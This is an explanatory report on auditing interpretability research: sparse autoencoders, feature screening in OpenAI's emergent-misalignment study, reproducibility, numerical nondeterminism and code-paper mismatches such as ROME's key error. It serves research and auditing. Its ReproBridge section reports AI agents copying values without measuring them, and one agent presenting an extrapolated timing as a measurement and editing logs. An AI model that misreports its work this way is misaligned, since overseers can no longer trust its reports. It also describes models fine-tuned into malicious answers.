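# Auditing and reproducing analyses of neural network features

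## What an analysis of neural network features consists of, and what it means to check one

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of it consists of claims about features, in which a researcher argues that some direction or unit inside the network represents something, such as French text or a sarcastic tone. Auditing such a claim means checking the code, statistics and judgement calls behind it to find out whether it holds. This requires knowing what the analysts did, and most of them follow roughly the same sequence of steps.

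### Activations, features and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each layer then computes new numbers from the old ones. These intermediate numbers are the model's activations. At a given layer and token, they form a vector, a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Analysts often take the vector from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

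The obvious approach is to read the vector one number at a time, neuron by neuron. This mostly fails. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition: the network represents more features than it has neurons, and it does so by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. The natural unit is then a direction in the activation space, and an activation vector $x$ is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

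$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is on the current input, and $b$ is a constant offset. On any input, nearly all the $f_i(x)$ are zero.

A feature is a direction or unit in a network's activations that someone claims represents something. The definition includes the claim because the field still has no satisfying formal definition, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) concede in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by 29 researchers.

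Nobody hands the analyst the directions $d_i$, so she has to estimate them. The common tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. It has two halves, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, write as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\big)$$

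$$\hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\, z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}$$

The encoder (first line) turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer list $z$, using the ReLU function to set negative entries to zero. The decoder (second line) produces a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ by adding up dictionary directions, the columns of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, weighted by the entries of $z$. Training minimises $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$. The first term penalises bad reconstructions, and the second penalises large entries in $z$, which pushes most of them to zero. Gao and colleagues prefer a variant, TopK, which drops the second term and keeps only the $k$ largest entries.

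Each entry of the dictionary is a latent, which is only a candidate feature until someone has shown what it represents. Many papers use "latent" and "feature" interchangeably, which makes it easy to lose track of how much their authors have shown.

### Reading a concept and changing it

One way to connect a concept to an activation is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns from activations to tell whether the concept is present. Gao and colleagues fitted the smallest possible probes, each using a single latent, on 61 yes-or-no tasks and recorded the best latent for each task. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it.

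In an intervention, researchers remove, replace or amplify an activation and check whether the output changes. Bricken and colleagues used both observation and intervention to study one latent that seemed to respond to Arabic script. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens, but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active and 98% of those on which its activation was above 5. When they set the latent to zero, the model's predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They also fixed it at its highest observed value after a prompt of the numbers 1 to 10, to see whether the model would continue in Arabic script. The two kinds of evidence agree, which makes the case a good deal stronger than either would alone.

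The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts claims about features into six levels by the evidence they need. The first level requires that some decoder can read something about the feature from the activations. The second requires that a decoder of a stated type can read it accurately, and the third that a method recovers the feature's own direction. The fourth level is substitution, where a reconstruction replaces the activations and the model behaves as before. The fifth covers causal claims, which require an intervention that changes behaviour through the pathway the researcher proposed. The sixth requires an account that predicts what happens under changes it was not fitted to. Claims about circuits belong to the higher levels. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out some behaviour.

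### One screening from start to finish

Feature screening means scoring thousands of latents or neurons on some contrast and keeping the highest-scoring ones for interpretation. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) ran a very large screening at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They studied a strange effect of fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. A model fine-tuned on insecure code or on wrong advice in one narrow field starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. After training on incorrect car-maintenance advice, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for ways to make money quickly.

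The team first collected activations using an SAE they had trained on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model. The SAE has 2.1 million latents, with 64 active per token. They ran it on the model before and after fine-tuning, over 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They then averaged each latent's activity over all tokens except those in the system message, which holds the standing instructions at the top of a conversation.

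The score of latent $i$ is the difference of two such averages:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{z}_i^{\,\mathrm{after}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\mathrm{before}}$$

They averaged this difference over nine misaligned models, ranked all the latents by the average and kept the top 1,000. They number each latent by its rank, so latent #10 has the tenth-largest average increase.

Wang and colleagues intervened on the 1,000 surviving latents before labeling them, though many analysts would assign labels at this point. They steered the original GPT-4o with each latent in turn by adding its decoder direction to the activation at every token, at 0.4 times the typical size of an activation there. Another copy of GPT-4o graded the answers against a rubric for malice. The team then ran a finer sweep on the 40 latents with the strongest effect, at strengths from 0.05 to 0.75, and for each one used the highest strength that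 kept incoherent answers at or below 10%. Without some such cap, strong steering can make the text incoherent, and a grader may mistake some of the incoherence for malice. Ten latents remained. Steering with them in the opposite direction also reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Of these ten latents, the one with the strongest effect on behaviour ranked only tenth by activation increase, and six ranked below 100th, the lowest at 573rd. A cutoff of 100 would have seemed as reasonable as a cutoff of 1,000, but it would have excluded those six before anyone tested them.

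The team then labelled the latents. They read the web texts and chat logs on which each latent was most active, and also had OpenAI's o3 model describe the latents. Automated labelling means having a language model write such descriptions and scoring how well they predict each latent's activity. Latent #10 was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters and, in chats, on jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get a model to ignore its safety rules. The vocabulary items closest to its direction included "killing" and "attackers". The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Some labels are less specific. The team labelled #401, which also steers the model, as miscellaneous fiction and narration from a "mixed-genre textual corpus", which could describe many latents.

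The last part of an analysis is the written claim. Wang and colleagues concluded that a toxic persona feature most strongly controls emergent misalignment, and that it can be used to predict whether a model is misaligned. The first claim depends on steering, which shows that pushing along the feature's direction can produce the behaviour, but not how fine-tuning makes the model misbehave. The team acknowledged that explaining this might require work at the level of circuits. The second claim depends on the finding that, among the models they examined, the change in #10's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

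### Where errors enter and why they are hard to see

Every stage of such a pipeline has its own ways of going wrong.

| Stage | Kind of error that can enter |
|---|---|
| Collect activations | Wrong layer or token position; tokens in the average that do not belong there |
| Encode with the SAE | Activations from another layer, or on another scale, than those the SAE learned from |
| Score on a contrast | The two sides differ in length, topic or format as well as in the concept |
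| Keep the top latents | Chance winners among thousands of comparisons; a cut-off that drops the real causes |
| Label | A description that is too broad, or that fits only the strongest examples |
| Intervene | Wrong sign or strength; general damage to the model that passes for a specific effect |
| Write the claim | A method section that differs from the code; a conclusion stronger than the evidence |

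Mistakes in a screening pipeline don't show up as a crash or an absurd result, as many do in ordinary software. Some latent will have the highest score whatever numbers go in, and a language model that has to describe that latent's top texts will usually come up with a theme.

An analysis can use the wrong layer index without anything in the output revealing it. Some software libraries return a model's activations as a list whose entry 0 is the input embedding, so entry 12 is the output of the twelfth layer. An analyst who counts layers from zero and requests entry 12 for layer 12 will get the output of layer 11 instead. But each layer only adds something to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers tend to have similar activations. An SAE trained on one will often reconstruct the other tolerably, with latents that respond to sensible-looking text. The ranking will still differ from the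 correct one, perhaps a lot.

A shift by one token can be just as hard to notice. Many of the latents that Wang and colleagues found track the character of a whole passage, and they are often most active on tokens with no visible connection to the concept. Someone looking at the highlighted tokens could hardly tell whether the highlighting had shifted one token to the right.

Comparing an analysis with a real language model's true features would expose such errors immediately, but those features are usually unknown, and analysts estimate them with the same methods that need checking. Bricken and colleagues relied on toy models early in their work because they knew the true features of those models. For the real network, they looked for one reliable measure of whether an SAE was working, found none that satisfied them, and used a mixture of methods that included inspection by eye.

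The usual scores are poor substitutes for an answer key. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but missed 33% of the variance outside a single dominant direction. Shi and colleagues cite work in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values came close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Scores for labels can mislead too. Gao and colleagues give the example of a latent that is active at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop". The description "the word stop" scores highly because the scoring rewards covering the cases where the latent is active and barely penalizes covering cases where it is inactive.

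An analyst can catch some of these errors with interventions. Latents from the wrong layer should steer the model badly, and she may notice this when she tests them. But she may instead keep the ten that steer best out of a thousand that mostly steer badly, and miss the error.

### Reproduction, robustness checks and replication

With no answer key, an auditor has to compare results with other results, and what a mismatch means depends on what she held fixed.

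Reproduction means obtaining the reported numbers from the original code and data. It requires a research package, which is the code, data, weights, settings and logs that authors release with a paper. Delisle and Tan published their code and SAEs, so a reader can rerun the evaluation and check whether it gives 99.96% and 33%. The release for the OpenAI screening contains the evaluation prompts, the graders and the code that generates the training data, but nobody outside the company can recompute the ranking because GPT-4o's weights are not public.

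A failed reproduction shows that the package and the paper do not match, but it does not show that the claim is false. The cause may be a real error, a missing setting, or a different software version, and small gaps are normal when a model samples its answers at random. A successful reproduction does not rule out errors, since a script with a wrong index will give the same wrong numbers every time.

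A robustness check repeats the analysis on the same question with other defensible choices. Two members of the original team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), did this for the ranking step of the OpenAI procedure in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*. They point out that the latents whose activity changes most need not cause the behaviour, so the procedure can miss the most relevant ones. Using a model fine-tuned on inaccurate health information, they made two lists of 100 latents. They chose one list by activation difference, as before, and the other by attribution, which uses the model's gradients to estimate how much each latent contributed to a misaligned answer. The attribution list contained more latents that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger.

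Changing the ranking did not change the general finding that single latents can steer misalignment, but it did change which latents were chosen for study. Such mixed outcomes are typical. When a result changes under a defensible alternative, the auditor learns that it depends on the choice and needs a separate argument about which choice was right. In this case, the argument is that attribution is meant to identify causes and activation difference is not. Even when a result doesn't change, every variant may share an earlier mistake, such as using activations from the wrong layer.

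Replication tests the same claim with new code, a new model or new data. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, tested OpenAI's claim on four openly available models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, using SAEs that other groups had trained. They changed the procedure by comparing a model fine-tuned on harmful advice with one fine-tuned on harmless advice from the same field, whereas OpenAI had compared it with the original model. They also read the latents' labels first and steered only the 30 or so per model that looked relevant.

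About a fifth of these candidate latents induced misalignment. The strongest, in Gemma 3 27B, activated on attempts to put the assistant into an "evil" mode. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% from the harmful fine-tuning. This is good support for the claim that persona-like latents can control the effect. The ranking is less well supported, because a latent's rank by activation shift did not correlate with how well it steered.

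If they had found nothing, the result would have been hard to interpret. The original finding might have been wrong, or it might have been true of GPT-4o but not of smaller models. The borrowed SAEs might also have lacked the right latents, or the selection by label might have discarded them. A failed replication limits how broadly a claim applies, at least until someone works out which of the changes made the difference. It rarely shows where the error is in the original analysis. To find it, the auditor has to read the original code.

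## Fixing the claims to be checked and re-running the released code

Re-running the released code usually takes less effort than any other check in an audit, and it gives the auditor a working copy of the analysis that she will need for later checks. Before she runs anything, she has to decide which numbers she is trying to reproduce and how closely her results must match them.

### Listing the claims

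The auditor lists every claim in the paper that rests on a measurement, along with the number, the figure or table that reports it, and the script that should produce it. An entry for Delisle and Tan's SAEs would contain the 99.96% of variance explained, the layer, the texts, the formula for explained variance, and the file that computes it. Some claims may turn out to have no script, and it's better to learn that before spending a week on the others.

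You often can't tell from a metric's name how to calculate it. *ReproBridge* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) studied how well AI agents can re-run machine-learning papers. One of those papers did not explain how to combine the distances for several mathematical expressions. An agent added up four distances and reported 60, when the intended figure was their mean, 15. Papers on features leave similar gaps, such as whether an average is taken over tokens or over texts. The auditor should write down her interpretation before running the code, because afterwards she will be tempted to choose whichever one gives the published number.

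### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance also has to come before the result. Wang, Meng and colleagues write a measurement as

$$Y = \mu + D + \varepsilon$$

Here $\mu$ is the average result of following the paper's procedure faithfully, and $\varepsilon$ is random variation between runs. $D$ is the shift caused by departing from the procedure, such as by using the wrong layer. Repeating the run averages out $\varepsilon$ but does not reduce $D$.

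To estimate the random part, the team had five people run each experiment on separate servers. From the mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$ of the five results, they calculated an acceptance range:

$$\bar{x} \pm \max\!\left(2.78\, s\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{5}},\;\; 0.01\,|\bar{x}|\right)$$

The first term gives a 95% prediction interval for one further run, and the second sets a minimum tolerance of 1%. Suppose the share of misaligned answers in five runs of a steering experiment is 60, 61, 62, 63 and 64%. The range is about 57.2 to 66.8%. Very noisy runs would give a range so wide that almost any result would pass.

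The 1% minimum tolerance can also be too loose. If a re-run of Delisle and Tan's evaluation gave 99.0% instead of 99.96%, it would pass, even though the unexplained share of the variance would have grown 25-fold, from 0.04% to 1%. When a score is this close to 100%, the tolerance should apply to the unexplained share.

A test that sets a lower limit also needs an upper limit. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes a method that divides a layer's output among its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. The heads' shares should add up to what the layer writes into the residual stream. The OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 models rescale the output after the heads run, and a calculation that skips this step gives a total about three times too large. A test that only requires the shares to cover, say, 90% of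 the output would accept that total.

Steps without randomness should match almost exactly. Yeung (2026), in *How Small Can We Go?*, also got an identical result when retraining an SAE on the same data with the same seed. In an alignment check, the same study found that shifting the activations by one token reduced their correlation with the originals to between 0.15 and 0.38. An auditor could therefore easily catch such a shift with even a small file of released activations to compare against, unless that file contained the same shift.

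### Pinning the versions

Pinning a component means recording its exact version so that a later run uses the same one. A feature analysis needs to pin the model revision, SAE weights, dataset, tokenizer, software libraries, numerical precision and random seeds. The tokenizer is easy to forget, but a tokenizer that adds a start-of-text token shifts every later token by one position.

The SAE weights matter because retraining is so sensitive to small changes. Yeung changed one in every million stored activation values by the smallest step that a 32-bit number allows, then retrained the SAE with the same seed. Only 70.5% of the original's regularly active latents had a close match in the new SAE. Changing the seed has an even larger effect, as a later section discusses. An auditor who has the training script but not the trained SAE therefore can't count on finding the paper's latents in a retrained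 one.

Rounding the model's weights can be just as disruptive. Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, rounded the weights of Gemma-2-2B while keeping the SAE and the texts fixed. The share of active latents that still correlated above 0.9 with their original activity was 99.1% at eight bits, 81.3% at seven and 51.3% at six. At seven bits the model had nevertheless become slightly better at predicting text, so an auditor who loads a compressed copy to fit her graphics card may see nothing wrong in its answers. Duan used the simplest rounding method, and more careful ones may do less harm.

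Software updates can change results without causing an error. In version 4.54 of Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used model library, the layers of Qwen and Llama models began returning activations directly instead of in a tuple (a list of items). Dumas (2025) reports in *nnterp* that this change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments. Code that took the first item of the tuple would now get the activations of the first text in the batch, and could continue with only those.

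Someone can replace a weights file and keep its name, so the name alone doesn't reliably identify the weights. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) saved a hash of the model weights, a short fingerprint computed from their contents, alongside the activations. Anyone can later hash a copy of the weights and compare the result with the saved hash to check whether the activations came from the same weights.

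### Why the same code can give different numbers

Even with every version pinned, two runs may differ because computers round after each addition, which makes the total depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models. The format has no values between 1 and about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 and 0.0027 first and then 1.0 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1.0.

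A graphics processor splits long sums into parts and adds them in an order that depends on the size of the job. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that a prompt processed in a batch can therefore give slightly different numbers from the same prompt processed alone. This can happen even at temperature zero, where the model always chooses its most probable token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny difference can reverse their order and may change everything the model writes afterwards.

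Yuan and colleagues measured the effect with four models under 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit precision. Accuracy varied by less than 2 points for the two models that do not write out long chains of reasoning. Yuan and colleagues recommend using 32-bit precision for single runs at zero temperature, and otherwise averaging several sampled runs and reporting error bars. The same advice applies to steering experiments, which also depend on generated answers.

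The software that computes attention can cause much larger differences. An appendix to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) compares several implementations on Qwen3.6-27B. One produced activation vectors whose cosine similarity to the reference fell to between 0.87 and 0.97, while two others stayed above 0.9999. The model still generated the same tokens with the faulty implementation as with the reference, because the problem appeared only in the mode the researchers used to collect activations. All the implementations agreed on the smaller Qwen3-8B, so an auditor who tested only that model, or compared only generated text, would have missed the problem.

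Interpretability libraries can also introduce differences. TransformerLens, one of the most popular, re-implements each model so that researchers can access its parts under uniform names. Dumas notes that this introduces numerical mismatches with the original model, but does not give their size. TransformerLens can also change the weights as it loads them, for example to subtract the mean from everything a layer writes into the residual stream. In models whose normalisation step already subtracts the mean, this changes the residual-stream vectors but not the predictions. An SAE trained on the original vectors then receives slightly different inputs.

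NNsight, another library, runs the original Hugging Face code instead. Dumas's nnterp adds uniform names to NNsight and tests each model as it loads, checking for example that activations have the expected shape and that an intervention changes the output. These tests caught the change in Transformers 4.54 on the first day, though Dumas presents them as sanity checks, not a guarantee. An auditor can find where two implementations diverge by running both on the same text and comparing their activations after each component. *Ekka* (2026) describes an automated version, which first has to match up components where the two programs divide the model differently.

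### A latent at its threshold

Most of these differences are tiny, but an SAE can enlarge them. Many SAEs use an activation function called JumpReLU, which sets a latent to zero unless its input exceeds a threshold and otherwise passes the input through unchanged. Suppose the threshold is 1.005 and the input is the bfloat16 sum from the earlier example. One order of addition gives 1.0078, which the latent outputs unchanged. The other order gives 1.0, so the latent outputs zero, even though the two inputs differ by less than 1%.

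In a TopK SAE, the flip affects two latents at once, because when one enters the top $k$, another has to drop out (*Beyond a Bag of Features*, 2026). An ordinary ReLU latent switches on at zero, so its value starts very small. Switching on therefore hardly changes the latent's average activity, but it does change the number of tokens on which the latent counts as active.

Such flips will mostly have little effect on averages over thousands of tokens. They are more likely to affect claims about a single prompt or a rare latent, and to change which entries near rank 1,000 make a top-1,000 list. When a latent is active in only one of the two runs, the auditor should compare its values before the threshold is applied. If they differ only in the last digits, rounding is enough to explain the flip, but a large gap means something else has changed.

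### Repairing release packages

ReproBridge, a study by researchers at Google and the University of Waterloo, provides the broadest recent evidence on re-running machine-learning papers. The researchers drew 50 papers at random from the 241 spotlight papers with code at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, and kept 36. They took 1,463 numbers from the main tables. The five human runs matched 70.3% of these numbers. For another 12.5%, the code ran but gave a different result. Missing files, broken dependencies or faulty code blocked 12.7%, and the remaining 4.4% needed too much computing power or restricted access.

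The team then had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 repair the packages. Each repaired package contains corrected code, instructions for building the software environment, a launcher for each experiment, and a guide that records the choices the paper had left open. In one package, the original code had labelled all 10,000 validation images as the same class. The model's loss (its prediction error) was 8.898 with the original code and 2.288 with the repaired code, compared with 2.303 in the paper. Another package needed an image-processing library that would not install on the team's processors, and Claude fixed this by recording a combination of versions that worked.

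AI agents in fresh sessions then tried to reproduce the 1,029 numbers confirmed in the human runs. In the first evaluation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced 72.1% of them with the original packages and 91.8% with the repaired ones. Across four models and three evaluations, the average rose from 76.4% to 92.6% with the repaired packages. The team had already removed every number that could not be confirmed in the human runs, so these percentages aren't reproduction rates for the field.

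In a smaller test on 12 papers, Wang, Meng and colleagues removed one part of the repaired package at a time. Removing the corrected code lowered success by 5.2 percentage points, and removing the guide lowered it by 3.8. So written explanations of the settings help even when the code runs.

The 36 papers include one by La Rosa and Gilpin on explaining individual neurons, which is close to the labelling step of a feature analysis. Sonnet 4.6 reproduced none of its 21 numbers from the original package and 6 from the repaired one, while Opus 5 went from 14 to 20. One paper can't show how reproducible feature analyses are in general, but this one was clearly among the harder ones to reproduce. Repairs can also do harm. Across all four models, 813 failed attempts became successes but 136 successes became failures, partly because everyone who uses a repaired package can inherit a wrong setting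 from it.

### When a number matches for the wrong reason

Sonnet 4.6 obtained 805 matching numbers from the original packages. A separate AI auditor traced each number to the run that produced it and declared 63 invalid, which lowered the success rate from 78.2% to 72.1%. A second AI auditor rejected 41 of the same 805. To test both auditors, two people examined 818 outcomes from eight papers and found 39 invalid. The first auditor caught 31 of these and wrongly rejected four valid outcomes, so its judgements are useful but not final.

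The grounds for rejection included copying a value without measuring it, replacing the prescribed measurement with another, and choosing a result after seeing several. In one case, an agent measured training times of about 32.5 seconds, extrapolated to the full dataset, reported the resulting 206 seconds as a measurement, and then edited the logs. Both figures were within the tolerance, so only the record of the run could reveal the substitution.

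A match can mislead even without such a shortcut. A plotting script may load a results file that came with the package and print the original number again instead of recomputing it. The auditor can prevent this by moving all saved results elsewhere before the re-run. A loader can also fail without raising an error. In another of the 36 packages, the program found no data but still finished and wrote a plausible table of results.

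A rerun can match the published number despite an error if the metric is insensitive to that error. When Yeung trained SAEs on increasingly compressed activations, the unexplained variance only moved from 0.1355 to 0.1361, while the share of original latents that reappeared fell from 60.6% to 37.6%. An auditor who reproduced the first figure would have learned very little about the second. Changing a setting that should affect the result, such as the layer number, and rerunning the script can help reveal this problem. If the result stays the same, either the script ignores the setting or the metric cannot detect the change.

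### What outsiders cannot re-run

All of this assumes that the auditor has the model's weights. Wang, Meng and colleagues excluded 14 papers, four of them mainly because their experiments depended on closed models, which outsiders can use only through a company's interface. An auditor may be able to repeat a test of the model's answers through such an interface, but a feature analysis needs the activations, which companies rarely provide.

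She can still read the method, check the published figures against each other and try the procedure on an open model. For example, Anthropic's researchers reported that their closed model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas by first representing "Texas". In *circuit-tracer*, Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) looked for the same step in the open model Gemma-2-2B. They used transcoders, relatives of SAEs that learn to predict a layer's output from its input. They found Texas features, and when they turned these down and turned California features up, the model's most likely answer changed from Austin to Sacramento.

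They describe the result as easy to reproduce, but in this report's terms it is a replication because it used a different model and different transcoders. It makes the general finding more believable, but it cannot show whether Anthropic's code had a wrong index or whether Anthropic's published numbers are correct. Only someone with access to Haiku's weights could check that.

Open models don't remove the problem entirely, because many analyses use a closed model to label latents or grade answers. The auditor can recompute the activations but may not be able to reproduce the labels or grades, since the provider may have changed or withdrawn the closed model. If the researchers saved its original responses, she can at least recalculate everything computed from them.

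## Comparing the code with the method described in the paper

Re-running the code repeats any mistakes in it, so the auditor also has to check line by line that the code does what the paper describes. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026), a study of bioinformatics software, treats whether the code matches the paper as a separate question from whether anyone can repeat the experiment.

In *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real mismatches between papers and their code. These came from 72 papers, mostly in AI, and were found through complaints on GitHub and reports by people who had tried to reproduce the papers. In 55% of the cases, the code follows a different logic from the text. In one, the paper scales and shifts a layer's values by two learned vectors, but the code first squeezes both vectors into the range from 0 to 1. In the remaining cases, either the code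 contains an important step that the paper leaves out, or the paper describes a step missing from the code.

The suggested causes of mismatches between a paper and its code are ordinary. The person who writes the paper may not have written the code, authors simplify the text to make it readable, and someone may change the code after the text is finished. The collection can't show how common mismatches are, because it contains only those that somebody noticed and reported.

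### Two keys in ROME

The best-documented case concerns ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method for changing a single fact in a language model. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) argued that a small change to one MLP (the part of a layer that processes each token separately) is enough to do this. Researchers have since used ROME in work on interpretability and on making models forget information.

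ROME treats a weight matrix $W_0$ in the MLP as a lookup table. The matrix receives a key, a vector that represents the subject of the fact (such as "the United States"), and returns a value, a vector that leads the model to the rest of the fact (such as the president's name). To change the fact, ROME looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that returns a new value $v_e$ for the key $k_e$. The published solution is

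$$\hat W = W_0 + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \frac{(v_e - W_0 k_e)\,u^{T}}{u^{T} k_e}, \qquad u = C_0^{-1} k_e$$

Here $C_0$ is a matrix computed in advance from many other keys. Multiplying $\Delta$ by $k_e$ cancels the denominator and leaves $v_e - W_0 k_e$, so $\hat W k_e = v_e$, as intended. The update has rank one because it is a column vector times a row vector.

A subject's key depends on the words that come before it. To make the edit hold in different contexts, ROME averages the key over $N$ copies of the prompt $p$, each with a different random text $x_i$ in front:

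$$k_e = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} k(x_i \oplus p), \qquad k_e^{o} = k(p)$$

The second key, $k_e^o$, comes from the plain prompt with nothing in front. The published update uses only the averaged key. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found that the released code instead computes

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{imp}} = \frac{(v_e - W_0 k_e^{o})\,u^{T}}{u^{T} k_e^{o}}$$

with $u$ still computed from the averaged key.

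In the ROME code, one function computes $u$ from the prompts with random text in front, and another looks up the key for the plain prompt. Each function looks reasonable by itself, which may explain how the mismatch happened.

The mix-up matters most in the denominator. In the published formula, $u^T k_e$ is the squared length of the averaged key, on a scale set by $C_0$, so it is always positive and is small only when the key is small. In the code, the denominator is an inner product of two different keys, which is close to zero whenever they are nearly perpendicular on that scale. Suppose $C_0$ is the identity matrix, $k_e = (1, 0)$ and $k_e^o = (0.01, 1)$. The published denominator is then 1 and the code's is 0.01, which on its own makes the update 100 times larger.

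### What the error did

Before anyone noticed the error, several groups had found that a single ROME edit could break a model, making it repeat one word and fail at every other task. Gupta and a different set of co-authors had named these "disabling edits", and researchers studied them as a property of the method because ROME seemed unable to change certain facts without breaking the model. When Gupta and colleagues looked for the cause, they first examined the mathematics. They found no reason there for such large updates, so they turned to the code.

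They corrected the code to use the averaged key everywhere, and compared the corrected version with the original on 5,000 facts. The score in the table is the harmonic mean of three percentages: how often the model gives the new fact a higher probability than the old one, how often it does so on paraphrased prompts, and how often it still gets unrelated facts right.

| Experiment | Original code | Corrected code |
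|---|---|---|
| Single edits, GPT-J | 89.32 | 92.22 |
| Single edits, GPT2-XL | 89.35 | 89.18 |
| 5,000 edits in sequence, GPT-J | 57.53 | 80.20 |

The single edits show almost no sign of a problem because each one starts from a fresh copy of the model, so an edit that disables the model can only spoil its own result. In a sequence, it also spoils every later result. The score of 57.53 is also worse than it looks, because all three percentages come from comparing the probabilities of two answers, and a model that was guessing would score around 50.

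The error was also hard to notice in single edits because the main test of an edit uses the plain prompt, for which the edited matrix returns exactly $v_e$. This is because multiplying $\Delta_{\mathrm{imp}}$ by $k_e^o$ gives $v_e - W_0 k_e^o$. An edit can therefore pass the test even when the update is very large. With the original code, 99.92% of the single edits to GPT-J passed, slightly more than with the corrected code.

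Gupta and colleagues also tried using the plain key everywhere, which gave 75.64 on the sequence of edits to GPT-J. This suggests that the collapse came from mixing the two keys, since either key works far better alone. Even with the corrected code, the model still gets gradually worse over a long sequence of edits.

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same inconsistency and investigated why it caused harm only for some facts. In GPT-J, the denominator averaged 0.04 for facts whose edits broke the model and 12.78 for 1,000 other facts. In GPT-2-XL, the averages were 0.04 and 9.60. A single edit could raise GPT-2-XL's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, from 69 to about 26,000. With consistent keys, the highest perplexity was 71.

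In nearly all of these cases, the subject was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token has no earlier tokens to draw on, and in these models its vectors differ greatly from those of later tokens. Adding random text in front moves the subject out of the first position, so the averaged key is far from the plain key. Llama and Mistral models avoid this problem because their tokenizers put a special token at the start. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, those models collapsed too.

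Yang and colleagues also found a limit to the correction. The corrected code has difficulty with first-token subjects, which the original error had hidden. For the facts whose edits used to break GPT-2-XL, it inserted the new fact only 5% of the time, compared with over 90% for ordinary facts. The corrected formula guarantees the new value for the averaged key, but the test uses the plain one. When they also put random text in front of the test prompts, success rose to 100%, although the edits still often failed on paraphrases.

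Someone auditing work built on ROME would therefore need to check which experiments that work relies on. Overall scores for separate edits change little, but new experiments are needed to test claims that certain facts are inherently uneditable or that long sequences of edits cause sudden collapse.

### One name for two calculations

A mismatch can also arise when two groups use the same name for different calculations. Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, describes such a case in *StefanHex's Shortform*, a series of notes on the forum LessWrong. He wanted to know whether SAEs do well only because activations fall into clusters, so he tried k-means, a standard method that sorts points into a fixed number of clusters and replaces each point with the centre of its cluster. He then compared the explained variance of k-means with published scores for SAEs on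 the small model Pythia-70M.

Heimersheim first reported that k-means clustering explained up to 90% of the variance, and that only SAEs with more than 100 active latents could match it. This would have counted against SAEs, because k-means describes each activation with a single cluster. A reader, Josh Engels, was suspicious because he expected even an SAE with few active latents to do at least as well as k-means. Engels wrote his own clustering code and got 60%. When he used Heimersheim's code to calculate the explained variance, he got 72%, which suggested that part of the gap came from that calculation.

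Heimersheim had forgotten to subtract the mean. Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with how far the activations lie from their mean $\mu$. He had used their distance from zero, which is larger and therefore makes the error look smaller. His logs give both versions:

| Layer and number of clusters | As first computed | Mean subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 3, 4,096 clusters | 88.9% | 85.7% |
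| Layer 3, 16,384 clusters | 90.2% | 87.4% |
| Layer 4, 4,096 clusters | 80.4% | 72.0% |
| Layer 4, 16,384 clusters | 82.6% | 75.1% |

Heimersheim considered this the minor problem. The major one was that he had computed the unexplained share of the variance in one way for k-means, while SAEBench, the set of SAE tests that supplied the other scores, computed it in another:

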